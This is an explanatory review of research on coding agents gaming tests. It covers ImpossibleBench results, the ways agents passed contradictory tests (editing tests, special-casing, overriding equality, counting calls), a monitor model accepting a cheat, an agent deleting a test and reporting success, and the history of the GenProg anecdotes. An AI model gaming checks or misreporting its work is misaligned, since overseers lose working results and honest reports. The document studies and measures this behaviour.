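It is hard to tell from a passing test whether an agent solved the task or cheated. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by giving agents tests that contradict the written task and telling them that the written task takes priority. An agent that follows the written task must fail the tests, so the researchers count every pass as cheating.

They built the tasks from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard programming problems, and SWE-bench supplied 349 tasks from real software projects, most of which involve several files. Each task comes in two versions:

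- In the *one-off* version, one test expects a wrong answer. One problem asks for the number of integers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right count for a particular range is 2, and the altered test demands 3.
- In the *conflicting* version, the original test stays and a second one demands a different result for the same input.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues then ran the original developers' patch and an empty patch against these tests, and removed any task where either patch passed. They removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

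Passing the tests does not quite prove that an agent cheated. One of the paper's own examples requires an error message to match "random_attr" and then requires it to match "prop". The tests search for each word inside the message, so a message containing both would pass. Such a message might be poor, but calling it dishonest would be a stretch. These loopholes are probably uncommon, because very few agents passed when they could not see the tests.

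In the main experiments, agents could read and change the test files and received feedback on failed submissions. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5's rate depended heavily on the task and the wording of the instructions.

| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict instructions | 54% |
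| SWE-bench, conflicting | looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | option to stop and call a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | strict instructions | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | looser instructions | 92% |

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% of cases and o3 in 49%. The average across all the models Zhong and colleagues tested was 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

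Every version of the LiveCodeBench instructions forbade changing the tests. The loosest also asked the agent to pass all the tests, which was impossible on these tasks without cheating. Dropping that request made little difference, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated in more than 85% of cases. The strictest version told the agent to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape the code around it. With this version, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wording mattered much less on SWE-bench.

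### How the agents passed

Only some of these passes came from edited tests. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful attempts into four types: changing the tests, special-casing, recording earlier calls, and overriding the comparison.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 passed half the tasks, so it would have edited tests on about two in five, though this estimate is rough because the 79% combines runs with two different sets of tools. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14% of their successful attempts. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly wrote special cases instead.

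In one run, a test required two objects to be different. The instructions said in capitals not to modify the tests, and they also told the agent to report any flawed test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead reversed the test to require that the objects be the same, and added a comment explaining that this was how Python classes behave. The comment may well have been right about Python, since the researchers had made the test wrong on purpose.

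Taking over the comparison leaves the test file untouched. In Python, the expression `a == b` can run code that belongs to `a`. If the tested program supplies `a`, it also supplies part of the comparator. The upload function could return an object of this type in place of a word:

```
class Answer:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

If `upload(n)` returned an object that counted as equal to any string, tests that required "accept" and tests that required "reject" would all pass. GPT-5 wrote a similar patch for Django, a framework for building websites. A test required one error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the code in an object that counted as equal to any string. o3 went further on another Django task, which required two objects to be unequal and later equal. It changed the "less than" comparison so that running it switched the result of later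 equality comparisons.

A patch that records earlier calls can also pass a contradictory test, which a plain special case cannot. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a database function so that it returned one answer on the test's first call and a different answer on the second.

### Hidden tests, read-only tests and a way to stop

Hiding the tests from the agents brought the cheating rate close to zero. It also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks, since a visible test often clarifies a vague description.

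Making the tests read-only kept legitimate scores high. Zhong and colleagues reversed any changes to the test files before scoring, so editing them did not improve a model's score. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which relied mainly on editing. It did not stop special-casing or objects that compare equal to everything, because both are in the program's own code. The protection therefore depends on which method a model uses, and nothing prevents a model from switching once editing stops working.

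Letting agents end a task by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human help reduced cheating most for the OpenAI models. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on solvable tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on the solvable tasks rose only from 80% to 83%.

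Zhong and colleagues also tested whether language models could recognise cheating from a record of the agent's work. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the task was to stop Django from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it precedence and said this preserved backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, acting as the monitor, accepted the explanation.

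These high rates may not carry over to most everyday tasks, where an agent can fix the bug. The tests here can't be passed without cheating, so the rates measure what agents do when they can only cheat, give up or keep failing. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of harder ones. They suggest that an agent has to understand a large project fairly well even to cheat in it.

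*When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment in which four models worked on a sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the evaluation, sometimes after being explicitly told not to. They often acknowledged in writing that their approach was dishonest.

### Newer models and real projects

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers more recent models, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) gives further results from the same benchmark in *OpenAI and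 Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal explains that these rates count tampering with the scorer together with other ways of undermining a goal or crossing a boundary, so they don't measure how often agents edit tests. In one scenario, which involved no tests, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The scenarios also differ from contradictory tests, so comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% with GPT-5's 54% would mean very little.

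*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes another approach to measurement by planting weaknesses in ordinary coding tasks and automatically detecting when an agent uses one. It doesn't rely on people or language models to judge each run, and the tasks don't have to be impossible.

There is less evidence from everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format could not get one of them to work, deleted it, and reported that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but the part of its summary about the tests gave only the number converted.

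*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects complaints users have posted publicly. A language model classified 45 of the 3,607 reports (1.2%) as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and people post about what annoys them, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents tamper with tests. The reports do suggest that users notice test tampering outside experiments.

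If agents share a test folder, one agent could delete a file and raise the scores of all the others, as one program did in GenProg. Agents can also copy one another, which GenProg's variants had no need to do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Restoring a deleted file would immediately end the deletion's effect on later candidates, but the effect of seeing an accepted cheat lasted longer. On a new problem with an empty record of past work, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

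## How the GenProg sorting and deleted-file stories reached the specification-gaming catalogs

AI safety researchers collect examples of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Two of GenProg's patches have become standard examples. One made a sorting program return an empty list, and the other deleted an expected-output file. The written record of both begins with a 2013 keynote by Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers.

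### Weimer's keynote

Weimer was speaking at a symposium on search-based software engineering, which applies search methods such as genetic programming to software problems. The printed version of the talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), contains neither story. It is three pages long, and most of it is a list of 24 references. The closest passage is in the abstract, where Weimer promises, "time permitting", a "frank discussion of mistakes made and lessons learned with GenProg".

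Both stories are in the slides for Weimer's talk, in a part he introduces as the "seamy underbelly" of the field. He compares automated program repair to a whiny child who, when told to get into the bathtub, points out that nobody mentioned washing. His first example is nullhttpd, the web server that lost its support for POST requests. The sorting story comes next, in four lines that list MIT Lincoln Laboratory as the tester, "the output of sort is in sorted order" as the requirement, and "always output the empty set" as GenProg's fix. The deleted-file story is on the following slide, which covers repairs of binary and assembly programs. The fix there is "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing".

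The slides don't include the code, the number of runs or the date of either event. "Sort" could mean the standard Unix command or a small program written for the test.

Weimer put the sorting story under "Test Quality", because the tests checked too little. He put the deleted-file story under "Test Framework", with the motto "Garbage In, Garbage Out", because the fault was in the framework that ran the tests. He treated both as lessons for people who write and run tests. Later in the talk, he suggested asking of any test whether an empty program could pass it.

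Later lecture slides on automated program repair, on the University of Michigan's website, repeat both stories word for word, including the missing "to" in the bathtub joke. They copy the keynote's account, so they are not a second source for it.

### The 2018 collection of anecdotes

Five years after the keynote, Joel Lehman and colleagues retold both stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They had asked researchers on several mailing lists for first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The paper does not identify who supplied the GenProg anecdotes, but its co-authors include Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and Eric Schulte, who had all worked on GenProg and were in a position to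 correct them.

The keynote used the GenProg stories as a warning about software tests. Lehman and colleagues included them in a collection meant to persuade biologists, among others, that evolution inside a computer is real evolution and can be just as inventive. They filed the stories under "misspecified fitness functions", meaning scores that reward something other than what the researcher wanted. Towards the end, they connected this group of anecdotes with AI safety, where researchers worry about reward functions that look sensible but lead to perverse results.

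The sorting story changed only a little. Lehman and colleagues add that the program sorted numbers and that it failed only sometimes. Weimer's "empty set" becomes an "empty list", which is the better term, because the members of a set have no order. (If the program printed its results, both phrases presumably mean that it printed nothing.)

The deleted-file story changed more than the sorting story. On Weimer's slide, a patch deletes one named file and prints nothing. In the collection, one candidate deletes all the target files, and every other candidate gets a perfect score too. The collection also omits the file names, the reference to assembly code, and the detail that the program printed nothing.

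Both versions can be true. GenProg might have reported the patch that deleted the file and printed nothing, while the rest of the population received perfect scores. But neither version contains the whole sequence, so anyone who tells it in full is combining the two accounts.

### The paper cited for the deleted file

Lehman and colleagues give a reference for each story, but neither leads to a published account. For the sorting story, they cite the printed pages of the keynote, which do not include it. For the deleted-file story, they cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer's 2010 paper on repairing assembly code.

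Schulte and colleagues do not report the event. Their randomly altered programs could have caused it, but the scoring does not quite match. In the 2018 account, the fitness function rewarded a small difference between the program's output and the target output, which suggests a graded score. In the 2010 experiments, a program's score was the weighted number of tests it passed. The two descriptions would agree if each test compared the outputs and passed when they matched, but the 2010 paper does not describe the individual tests in that detail.

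There is also reason to think that the deletion happened later, perhaps in work such as the smartphone experiments that led Schulte and others to stress sandboxing. Schulte and colleagues write that a repair could damage behaviour that no test protects, but that this "has not been a problem in practice". They would probably have qualified that claim if a candidate had already deleted the right answers and stopped producing output. In addition, the heading on Weimer's slide covers binary programs as well as assembly code, whereas the 2010 experiments used assembly code and Java bytecode.

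This account of the date is a guess. The citation is easier to explain. Lehman and colleagues probably meant it to identify the method and the people, but readers could easily take it as documentation of the event.

### Krakovna's list

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, combined several existing lists of misbehaving AI systems into one spreadsheet and invited people to add to it. A stored copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has separate entries for "Program repair - sorting" and "Program repair - files". It credits Lehman and colleagues for both, as well as for ten other entries, and James Koppel for the one about files. Both entries list Weimer's keynote as the original source. This improves on the 2018 collection, which cited the 2010 paper for the deleted file.

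Whoever wrote these entries seems to have worked directly from Weimer's slides. Each entry has a short description followed by an evaluation metric and a solution, both quoted in Weimer's words. A small copying error in the deleted-file entry supports this: the metric reads "compare youroutput.txt to trustedoutput.txt", without hyphens, although the solution has "trusted-output.txt". On Weimer's slide, both file names in the metric break across lines at the hyphen, while the one in the solution does not, so copying the slide's text would easily lose just those two hyphens.

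Boing Boing then reproduced the entry in an article about Krakovna's list, with the same two hyphens missing.

The descriptions above the quotations mix the two earlier accounts. The sorting entry uses "empty list" from the 2018 collection in its description and "empty set" from the slides in its quotation. The deleted-file entry takes the plural "files" from the collection and the missing output from the slides. The sorting entry omits MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so readers cannot tell that an outside organisation ran the test. The list also omits the other candidates' perfect scores and the remark that more tests led to a better repair.

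Some of this is unavoidable in a spreadsheet with one short description per example. Krakovna mainly put the summaries into a common format, shortened some of them and decided whether each example was really specification gaming, without trying to re-investigate every event. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) called the result a master list of "scholarly references", which overstates the sourcing of these two entries, since the scholarly publication behind them doesn't include either story.

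The list started with 30 examples and had grown to around 60 by 2020 (Google DeepMind, 2020). The GenProg stories now reached people who had no particular interest in program repair and would not have seen a keynote about it.

Of Weimer's stories, the sorting and deleted-file ones have the least documentation, but they reached both the 2018 collection and the stored copy of Krakovna's list. The story of the programs that slept forever reached only the collection. The nullhttpd patch is in neither, although it is the best documented because GenProg's developers described it in their research papers. The sorting and deleted-file stories are also the easiest to tell. Anyone can see what is wrong with a sort that returns an empty list, whereas the nullhttpd story requires explaining what a POST request is, and GenProg's developers have partly defended that patch.

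### How the details drifted

Janelle Shane's book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) brought the sorting story to general readers. Krakovna's list already credited Shane jointly for four entries about simulated creatures. An online encyclopedia article on reward hacking retells the sorting story, citing her book. In that version, GenProg had to prevent a list from containing sorting errors and did so by truncating the list.

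"Truncated" is the least accurate of the three descriptions. Truncating a list normally means cutting off its end, which can leave the rest out of order, as when [3, 1, 2] becomes [3, 1]. Only a list with at most one number is certain to pass, and in every earlier account, GenProg produces no numbers. The encyclopedia also places the error in the list instead of the program, so the story no longer clearly involves repairing code.

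The same article calls the deleted file `trusted-output.txt`, the name on Weimer's slide. It also describes the deletion as taking effect "globally", which resembles the account in the 2018 collection.

| Account | Sorting program | Deleted file |
|---|---|---|
| Weimer, slides | Always outputs "the empty set"; MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran the test | A patch deletes `trusted-output.txt` and outputs nothing |
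| *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* | Always returns an empty list; MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran the test | One candidate deletes all the target files, and every candidate gets a perfect score |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | Outputs an empty list; no evaluator named | GenProg "learns to delete" the target files and has the program output nothing |
| Encyclopedia article | Truncates the list; no evaluator named | GenProg deletes `trusted-output.txt` globally |

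These changes leave the main point of both stories intact, but they matter to anyone trying to reconstruct what happened. For instance, a test script that would pass the patch on Weimer's slide might not pass the other broken candidates in the 2018 account.

### How good the evidence is

Neither story is fully documented. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is the identified evaluator in the sorting story, but it does not appear to have published anything about the test, and none of the 2018 collection's co-authors lists it as an affiliation. As far as the record shows, Weimer was relaying what the laboratory found when it tried his tool. The deletion seems to have happened in the GenProg group's own experiments, so Weimer and Schulte are better witnesses to it. But they have not identified the program or the experiment, and the paper that Lehman and colleagues cite doesn't mention the deletion.

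No public copy of the buggy program, the test suite, the patch or a log of the run is known for either story. By contrast, other researchers could download GenProg's patches for libtiff and PHP, run them and find them wrong. Without the files, nobody can determine how often GenProg produced the empty list, whether it found better patches in other runs, or what the script that compared the outputs did.

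Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as "fact-checked". They explain how they gathered and selected the anecdotes, but not what the checking involved. Their selection also calls for some caution, because they wanted surprising and entertaining stories, and an account that has become neater over years of retelling is more likely to meet that standard. They themselves warn that stories passed on by word of mouth are prone to error and loss.

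There are still good reasons to believe the core of both stories. Weimer, the first person known to have told them, helped build GenProg, and they make the tool look bad. This shouldn't carry too much weight, because he told them in a light-hearted part of a talk, where such admissions do a speaker little harm. The neighbouring slides provide better evidence. GenProg's journal paper describes the nullhttpd patch. The story of a patched PHP interpreter that crashed but still passed its tests sounds at least as far-fetched as the one about the empty list, yet the group that built Kali later found the same misreading of crashes in GenProg's testing scripts. Where outsiders have been able to check Weimer's anecdotes, they have found the faults he described.

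The sorting patch would not be unusual for GenProg. One of its published patches from 2009 makes `uniq` behave as if every file were empty, and that patch also passed its tests. So the claim that GenProg once did something similar to a sorting program needs less support than a claim about something unprecedented would. The shared deletion is more unusual, and details such as the "several generations" before it rest on what the researchers remembered, perhaps years later.

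### Comparison with the neural-network tank story

An older AI story is much less well documented. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network performs perfectly, but somebody then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and all the others in another, so it has learned to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen looked for the story's origin and concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the incident probably never happened.

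The versions disagree on almost every detail. The tanks appear on cloudy days in some and on sunny days in others. The network distinguishes American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. In one version it detects the angle of the shadows, and in another, told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the difference lies in how the film was developed. The story is set variously in the early days of neural networks, the 1980s, or the Gulf War.

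Branwen and several others searched for more than five years and found only people citing one another. A real project in the early 1960s tried to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, but one of its researchers, Laveen Kanal, remembered it as a success. The researchers had also processed the images in a way that should have removed overall differences in brightness. Branwen thinks the story probably grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. If so, people retold a suggestion of what might have gone wrong as something that had happened.

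In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the tank story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that same year, in nearly the same words, but left out "legend". Krakovna's GenProg entries similarly dropped the mention of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Both retellings kept the memorable event but omitted information that a reader would need to judge it.

The GenProg stories lead back to a named developer of the tool, whereas the tank story has no traceable origin and nobody has identified a person who was there. Versions of the GenProg stories differ in a few details, but most of the differences are easy to explain. The only thing still missing is a record of the runs themselves.

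Branwen recommends that people stop repeating the tank story and use real examples instead. The web page making this recommendation became one of the sources for Krakovna's list, and many entries in the stored copy credit Branwen and link to a section of alternative examples. The GenProg stories therefore appear with cases that Branwen had gathered partly to replace a legend. I think they belong there as testimony from the people responsible for the experiments, though nobody else can rerun those experiments.

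### Whether the wording suggests intent

From the start, people have described GenProg as if it had motives. Weimer compared it to a whiny child in 2013. The 2018 collection says that GenProg "found an easier solution", calls the candidate that deleted the files "rogue", and describes the researchers as eventually overcoming evolution's "creative mischief". Hackaday compared such systems to a devious child who goes to bed as told but does not sleep. Boing Boing found some examples so clever that it was "almost impossible not to impute perverse motives" to the systems.

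The objection to this language is that GenProg could not do what it describes. A child who refuses to wash understands what the parent wanted, but GenProg had no description of the task. The empty list was "easier" only in the sense that random edits were more likely to produce it than to fix the sort. Deleting one statement can stop a program from producing any output, while fixing its sorting may take a particular change in a particular place.

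Lehman and colleagues would probably agree, since they write elsewhere in the paper that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity" and define surprise as something the experimenter experiences. Given those statements, "found an easier solution" is ordinary shorthand, like saying that water finds the easiest way downhill. But lists and news articles repeat the sorting story without the sentence about foresight, so their readers see only a story about mischief.

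The stories still belong in the catalogs despite this objection. Google DeepMind defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This definition doesn't require the system itself to intend anything, so it covers a random search as well as a system that plans. But the word "gaming" suggests intent, and a reader could mistake the GenProg cases for evidence of a system trying to cheat.

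In Krakovna's list, the entry for the deleted file has GenProg "learns to delete the target output files". The word "learns" is harder to defend as shorthand, because it would mean that deletion became more common by earning a better score. In the 2018 account, a single candidate deleted the files, and all the others got perfect scores without deleting anything. After that, deleting files gave a program no advantage, so selection could not favour it.

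## How people identify wrong patches and how often each form appears

To find out how common each form of wrong patch is, people have to read many ordinary patches and decide which ones are wrong. GenProg's best-known wrong patches show that strange results can pass a test suite, but they are a few memorable cases and can't be used to estimate these frequencies.

### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

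A reader usually starts with the patch and the code around it, works out what the edit changes, does the same for the fix by the program's developers, and looks for an input on which the two versions behave differently. For the upload function, a 500-megabyte file exposes the deletion, and a 60-megabyte file exposes the exception for n = 50. Anyone who doubts the verdict can run both versions on that file.

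Finding no such input is less conclusive, because the search may have missed one. The upload function is simple enough to check by reasoning about every n, but a web server is too complex for that.

A correct patch can look very different from the developers' fix. Changing the condition to `n >= 101` has the same effect as `n > 100`, because n is a whole number. A patch could also leave the faulty condition alone and add a line below it that sets the answer back to "accept" for files of up to 100 megabytes. Wu and colleagues note that in the study of 177 patches they cite, some correct patches changed a different part of the program from the developers' fix.

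The developers' fix is also an imperfect standard. Correctness depends on f\*(x), the output the program should give, but usually nobody has written that down. The reader uses d(x), the output of the developers' version, instead. This works only if d(x) is right and no other output would be acceptable.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) includes a pair of patches that shows the difficulty. A function in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, generates Python code, but it left out the comma that Python needs to recognise a one-element tuple (a fixed list), as in `(1,)`. The developers' fix adds a comma to every tuple, while a repair tool's patch adds one only if the tuple has exactly one element. The two versions differ on an empty tuple, where the developers' version is worse because it writes `(,)`, which is not valid Python.

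Wu and colleagues describe a larger check, in which Ye, Martinez and Monperrus re-examined 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Automatically generated tests found 16 that behaved differently from the developers' version. On inspection, ten of the 16 had been mislabelled and the other six were false alarms. Some of the false alarms involved inputs that the program was never meant to receive, or flaws in the developers' own fix.

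### What 84 Java patches looked like

In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues ran three repair tools on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in widely used Java projects. The tools were jKali, Nopol and jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg. Together they found 84 patches that passed all the tests, for 47 of the bugs.

One researcher studied each patch and presented the findings to a colleague in a live session. If they disagreed or had doubts, they labelled the patch "unknown". Each patch took between a couple of minutes and several hours, and the whole set took more than ten full days. For 21 of the patches, the researchers had to run a debugger or lacked the specialist knowledge to be sure.

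| Tool | Patches | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| All three | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

Martinez and colleagues describe two main kinds of wrong patch. When the tests barely check a feature, the patch removes the faulty behaviour. When the tests check more, the patch fits the specific test data, like the patches that work only for 2 × 2 matrices. The researchers do not count the patches of each kind. They do list 21 bugs, almost half of the 47 with a patch, for which jKali's deletion passed the tests but was wrong, or they could not tell whether it was correct.

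One of the 21 shows how a patch can belong to two forms. A method in a mathematics library draws random samples and returns them in an array. It crashed when a sample's type differed from the type the array was built to hold. The developers fixed this by letting the array hold any type. jKali instead deleted the line that puts each sample into the array, so the method now returns an array of the right length with nothing in it. The patch passed because the test checked only that the length was 1. It is a functionality deletion, but it passes in a similar way to the sorting program that returned an empty list.

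The form of a tool's wrong patches depends largely on the edits it can make. All of jKali's wrong patches are deletions, while Nopol's appear as odd guards, which are conditions placed in front of a statement. jGenProg can make more kinds of edits, but for one array bug it replaced the line with a statement that has no effect, which amounts to deleting the line.

Being able to make other edits helps with only some bugs. In one method, a call left out the mathematical function that the program was supposed to solve. jGenProg replaced that call with one from elsewhere in the class that included the function, which was the same fix the developers had made. Neither jKali nor Nopol could make that change.

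All three tools found a patch for 12 of the bugs. The researchers labeled all three patches wrong for six of these bugs and all three right for one. For another, Nopol found a correct condition where the other two tools made wrong patches. The six bugs would count as cases of deletion in a survey that ran only jKali and as wrong conditions in one that ran only Nopol, although the programs and tests were the same.

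Martinez and colleagues built all three tools, so they were judging their own work. They published an explanation of each verdict, which let other researchers check the verdicts.

### How far people agree about wrong patches

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) recruited 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools, including many that Martinez and colleagues had labelled. Each participant could see the generated patch, the original developers' fix, the source code and the failing tests. They could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the generated patch and the original fix were equivalent.

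Five people judged each of the 189 patches. All five gave the same answer for 118 patches (62%). Without the "I don't know" answers, the remaining answers matched for 155 (82%). A majority gave the same verdict on 187 patches, judging 152 incorrect and 35 correct.

Some agreement would occur by chance, particularly when most patches are wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

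where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average over pairs of participants was 0.69, which a common scale describes as "substantial".

Le and colleagues then compared these verdicts with the labels from the researchers who had built the tools.

| Majority of independent developers | Tool builders | Patches |
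|---|---|---|
| incorrect | incorrect | 133 |
| correct | correct | 33 |
| incorrect | correct | 10 |
| correct | incorrect | 2 |
| incorrect | unknown | 9 |

The two groups agreed on 166 of 187 patches, or 89%. This is reassuring overall, but the rate is high largely because many patches were plainly wrong. Of the 43 patches that the tool builders called correct, the majority rejected 10, or nearly a quarter. Published counts of correct patches are therefore less reliable than those of wrong patches.

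One of the disputed patches, jGenProg's patch for bug 73 in the mathematics library, appears to be among the 11 that Martinez and colleagues accepted. The majority judged it wrong, and an automatically generated test also exposed a difference from the developers' version.

The independent verdicts have limits too. Each participant received 27 patches and had agreed to spend up to an hour, which leaves little more than two minutes per patch. Le and colleagues later wrote to 11 people who had disagreed with a majority. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answers to match the majority after a second look.

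Le and colleagues found that automatically generated tests missed about two thirds of the wrong patches in their sample, so passing the tests was little evidence that a patch was correct. They used two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, and treated the developers' fixed version as correct. Of the 152 patches that the majority called wrong, DiffTGen exposed 27, Randoop exposed 31, and the two together exposed 51. The majority also rejected every patch the tools exposed, so in this sample a failed test was good evidence that a patch was wrong.

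Language models now do some of this reading. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which presents a benchmark of crashes in operating-system kernels, uses a model to compare agents' patches with the developers'. The model agreed with people's verdicts about 90% of the time in a check that drew on 79 bugs.

None of these figures measures agreement about the form of a wrong patch, because the participants never had to name the form. Two readers could agree that the patch that returns an empty array is wrong but classify it differently. Deletion is probably the easiest form to assign consistently, since a reader can check whether the program behaves like the original with a statement removed. Special-casing is harder because the reader has to decide whether a condition such as `-1 == b` reflects the problem or only the test data. Counts by form are more useful if they record the edit and the reason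 it passed separately.

Another approach evaluates patches with held-out tests instead of labels. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran GenProg and RSRepair on small student programs, using one test suite to make the patches and another to evaluate them. The median patch passed all the tests used to make it but only 75% of the held-out tests. The students' own fixes also failed some held-out tests. These scores measure how badly patches generalise, but they don't distinguish deletions from special cases or ordinary mistakes.

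### Wrong patches from coding agents

Most recent studies use SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in Python projects, or SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have screened. An agent receives the project and a written description of the issue, but not the tests used to check its patch.

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that SWE-bench had accepted from three systems: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write tests meant to pass on either the patch or the developers' fix and fail on the other. With these tests, they found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' fix.

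They sampled 77 of the 260 and judged them against the issue description, the test results and the developers' fix.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect: breaks something that worked | 11 |
| Incorrect: repairs only some of the affected inputs | 6 |
| Incorrect: makes an unrelated change to behaviour | 3 |
| Incorrect: contains a clear coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

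One partial repair was for a method in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that failed when a setting was a fraction between 0 and 1. After the patch, some fractions worked but others still caused an error. A SymPy patch contains a coding error: it tries to catch an undefined exception type, on a line the tests never reached.

The large uncertain group comes from gaps in the issue descriptions. In one case, the plotting library matplotlib failed to save a figure because one part of it could not be stored. CodeStory's patch left that part empty after reloading, but the developers' fix kept it available. The required behavior was not in the issue description, so Wang and colleagues gave no verdict.

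An estimated 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. The estimate assumes that the 260 patches contain wrong ones at the same rate as the sample, and adds those that only the developers' tests had caught. If every uncertain patch were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The estimate leaves out any wrong patch that neither set of tests exposed. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), an earlier manual analysis found that 12.75% of 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4 were wrong but passed the tests.

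In a later and much larger study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Another 7 confused data types, 6 mishandled a boundary, 1 had an off-by-one error, and 4 had other errors.

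Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that, for 53 of them, their new tests required patches to match details of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the share to 15.2%.

Their main example is debatable. A Django issue was about passing a database password to another program differently. The developers' version converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches did not, and they failed a new test that used a numeric password. The other program does need text, so the patches can fail, but the issue as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it does not mention numeric passwords. Wang and colleagues might have called these patches uncertain. The hand-sorting of the 100 patches had no uncertain category, which may partly explain why the 2026 study gives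 a higher rate.

### Whether the old forms still dominate

Neither study of SWE-bench Verified has a category for deletion, special-casing, suppressed output or interference with the test harness. The benchmark's rules make some of these forms less likely. Agents cannot see the tests, so they have no test input to copy, unlike the agents in EvilGenie, which could open the file of answers. The benchmark also applies the developers' changes to the test files before scoring, so agents gain less by editing those files.

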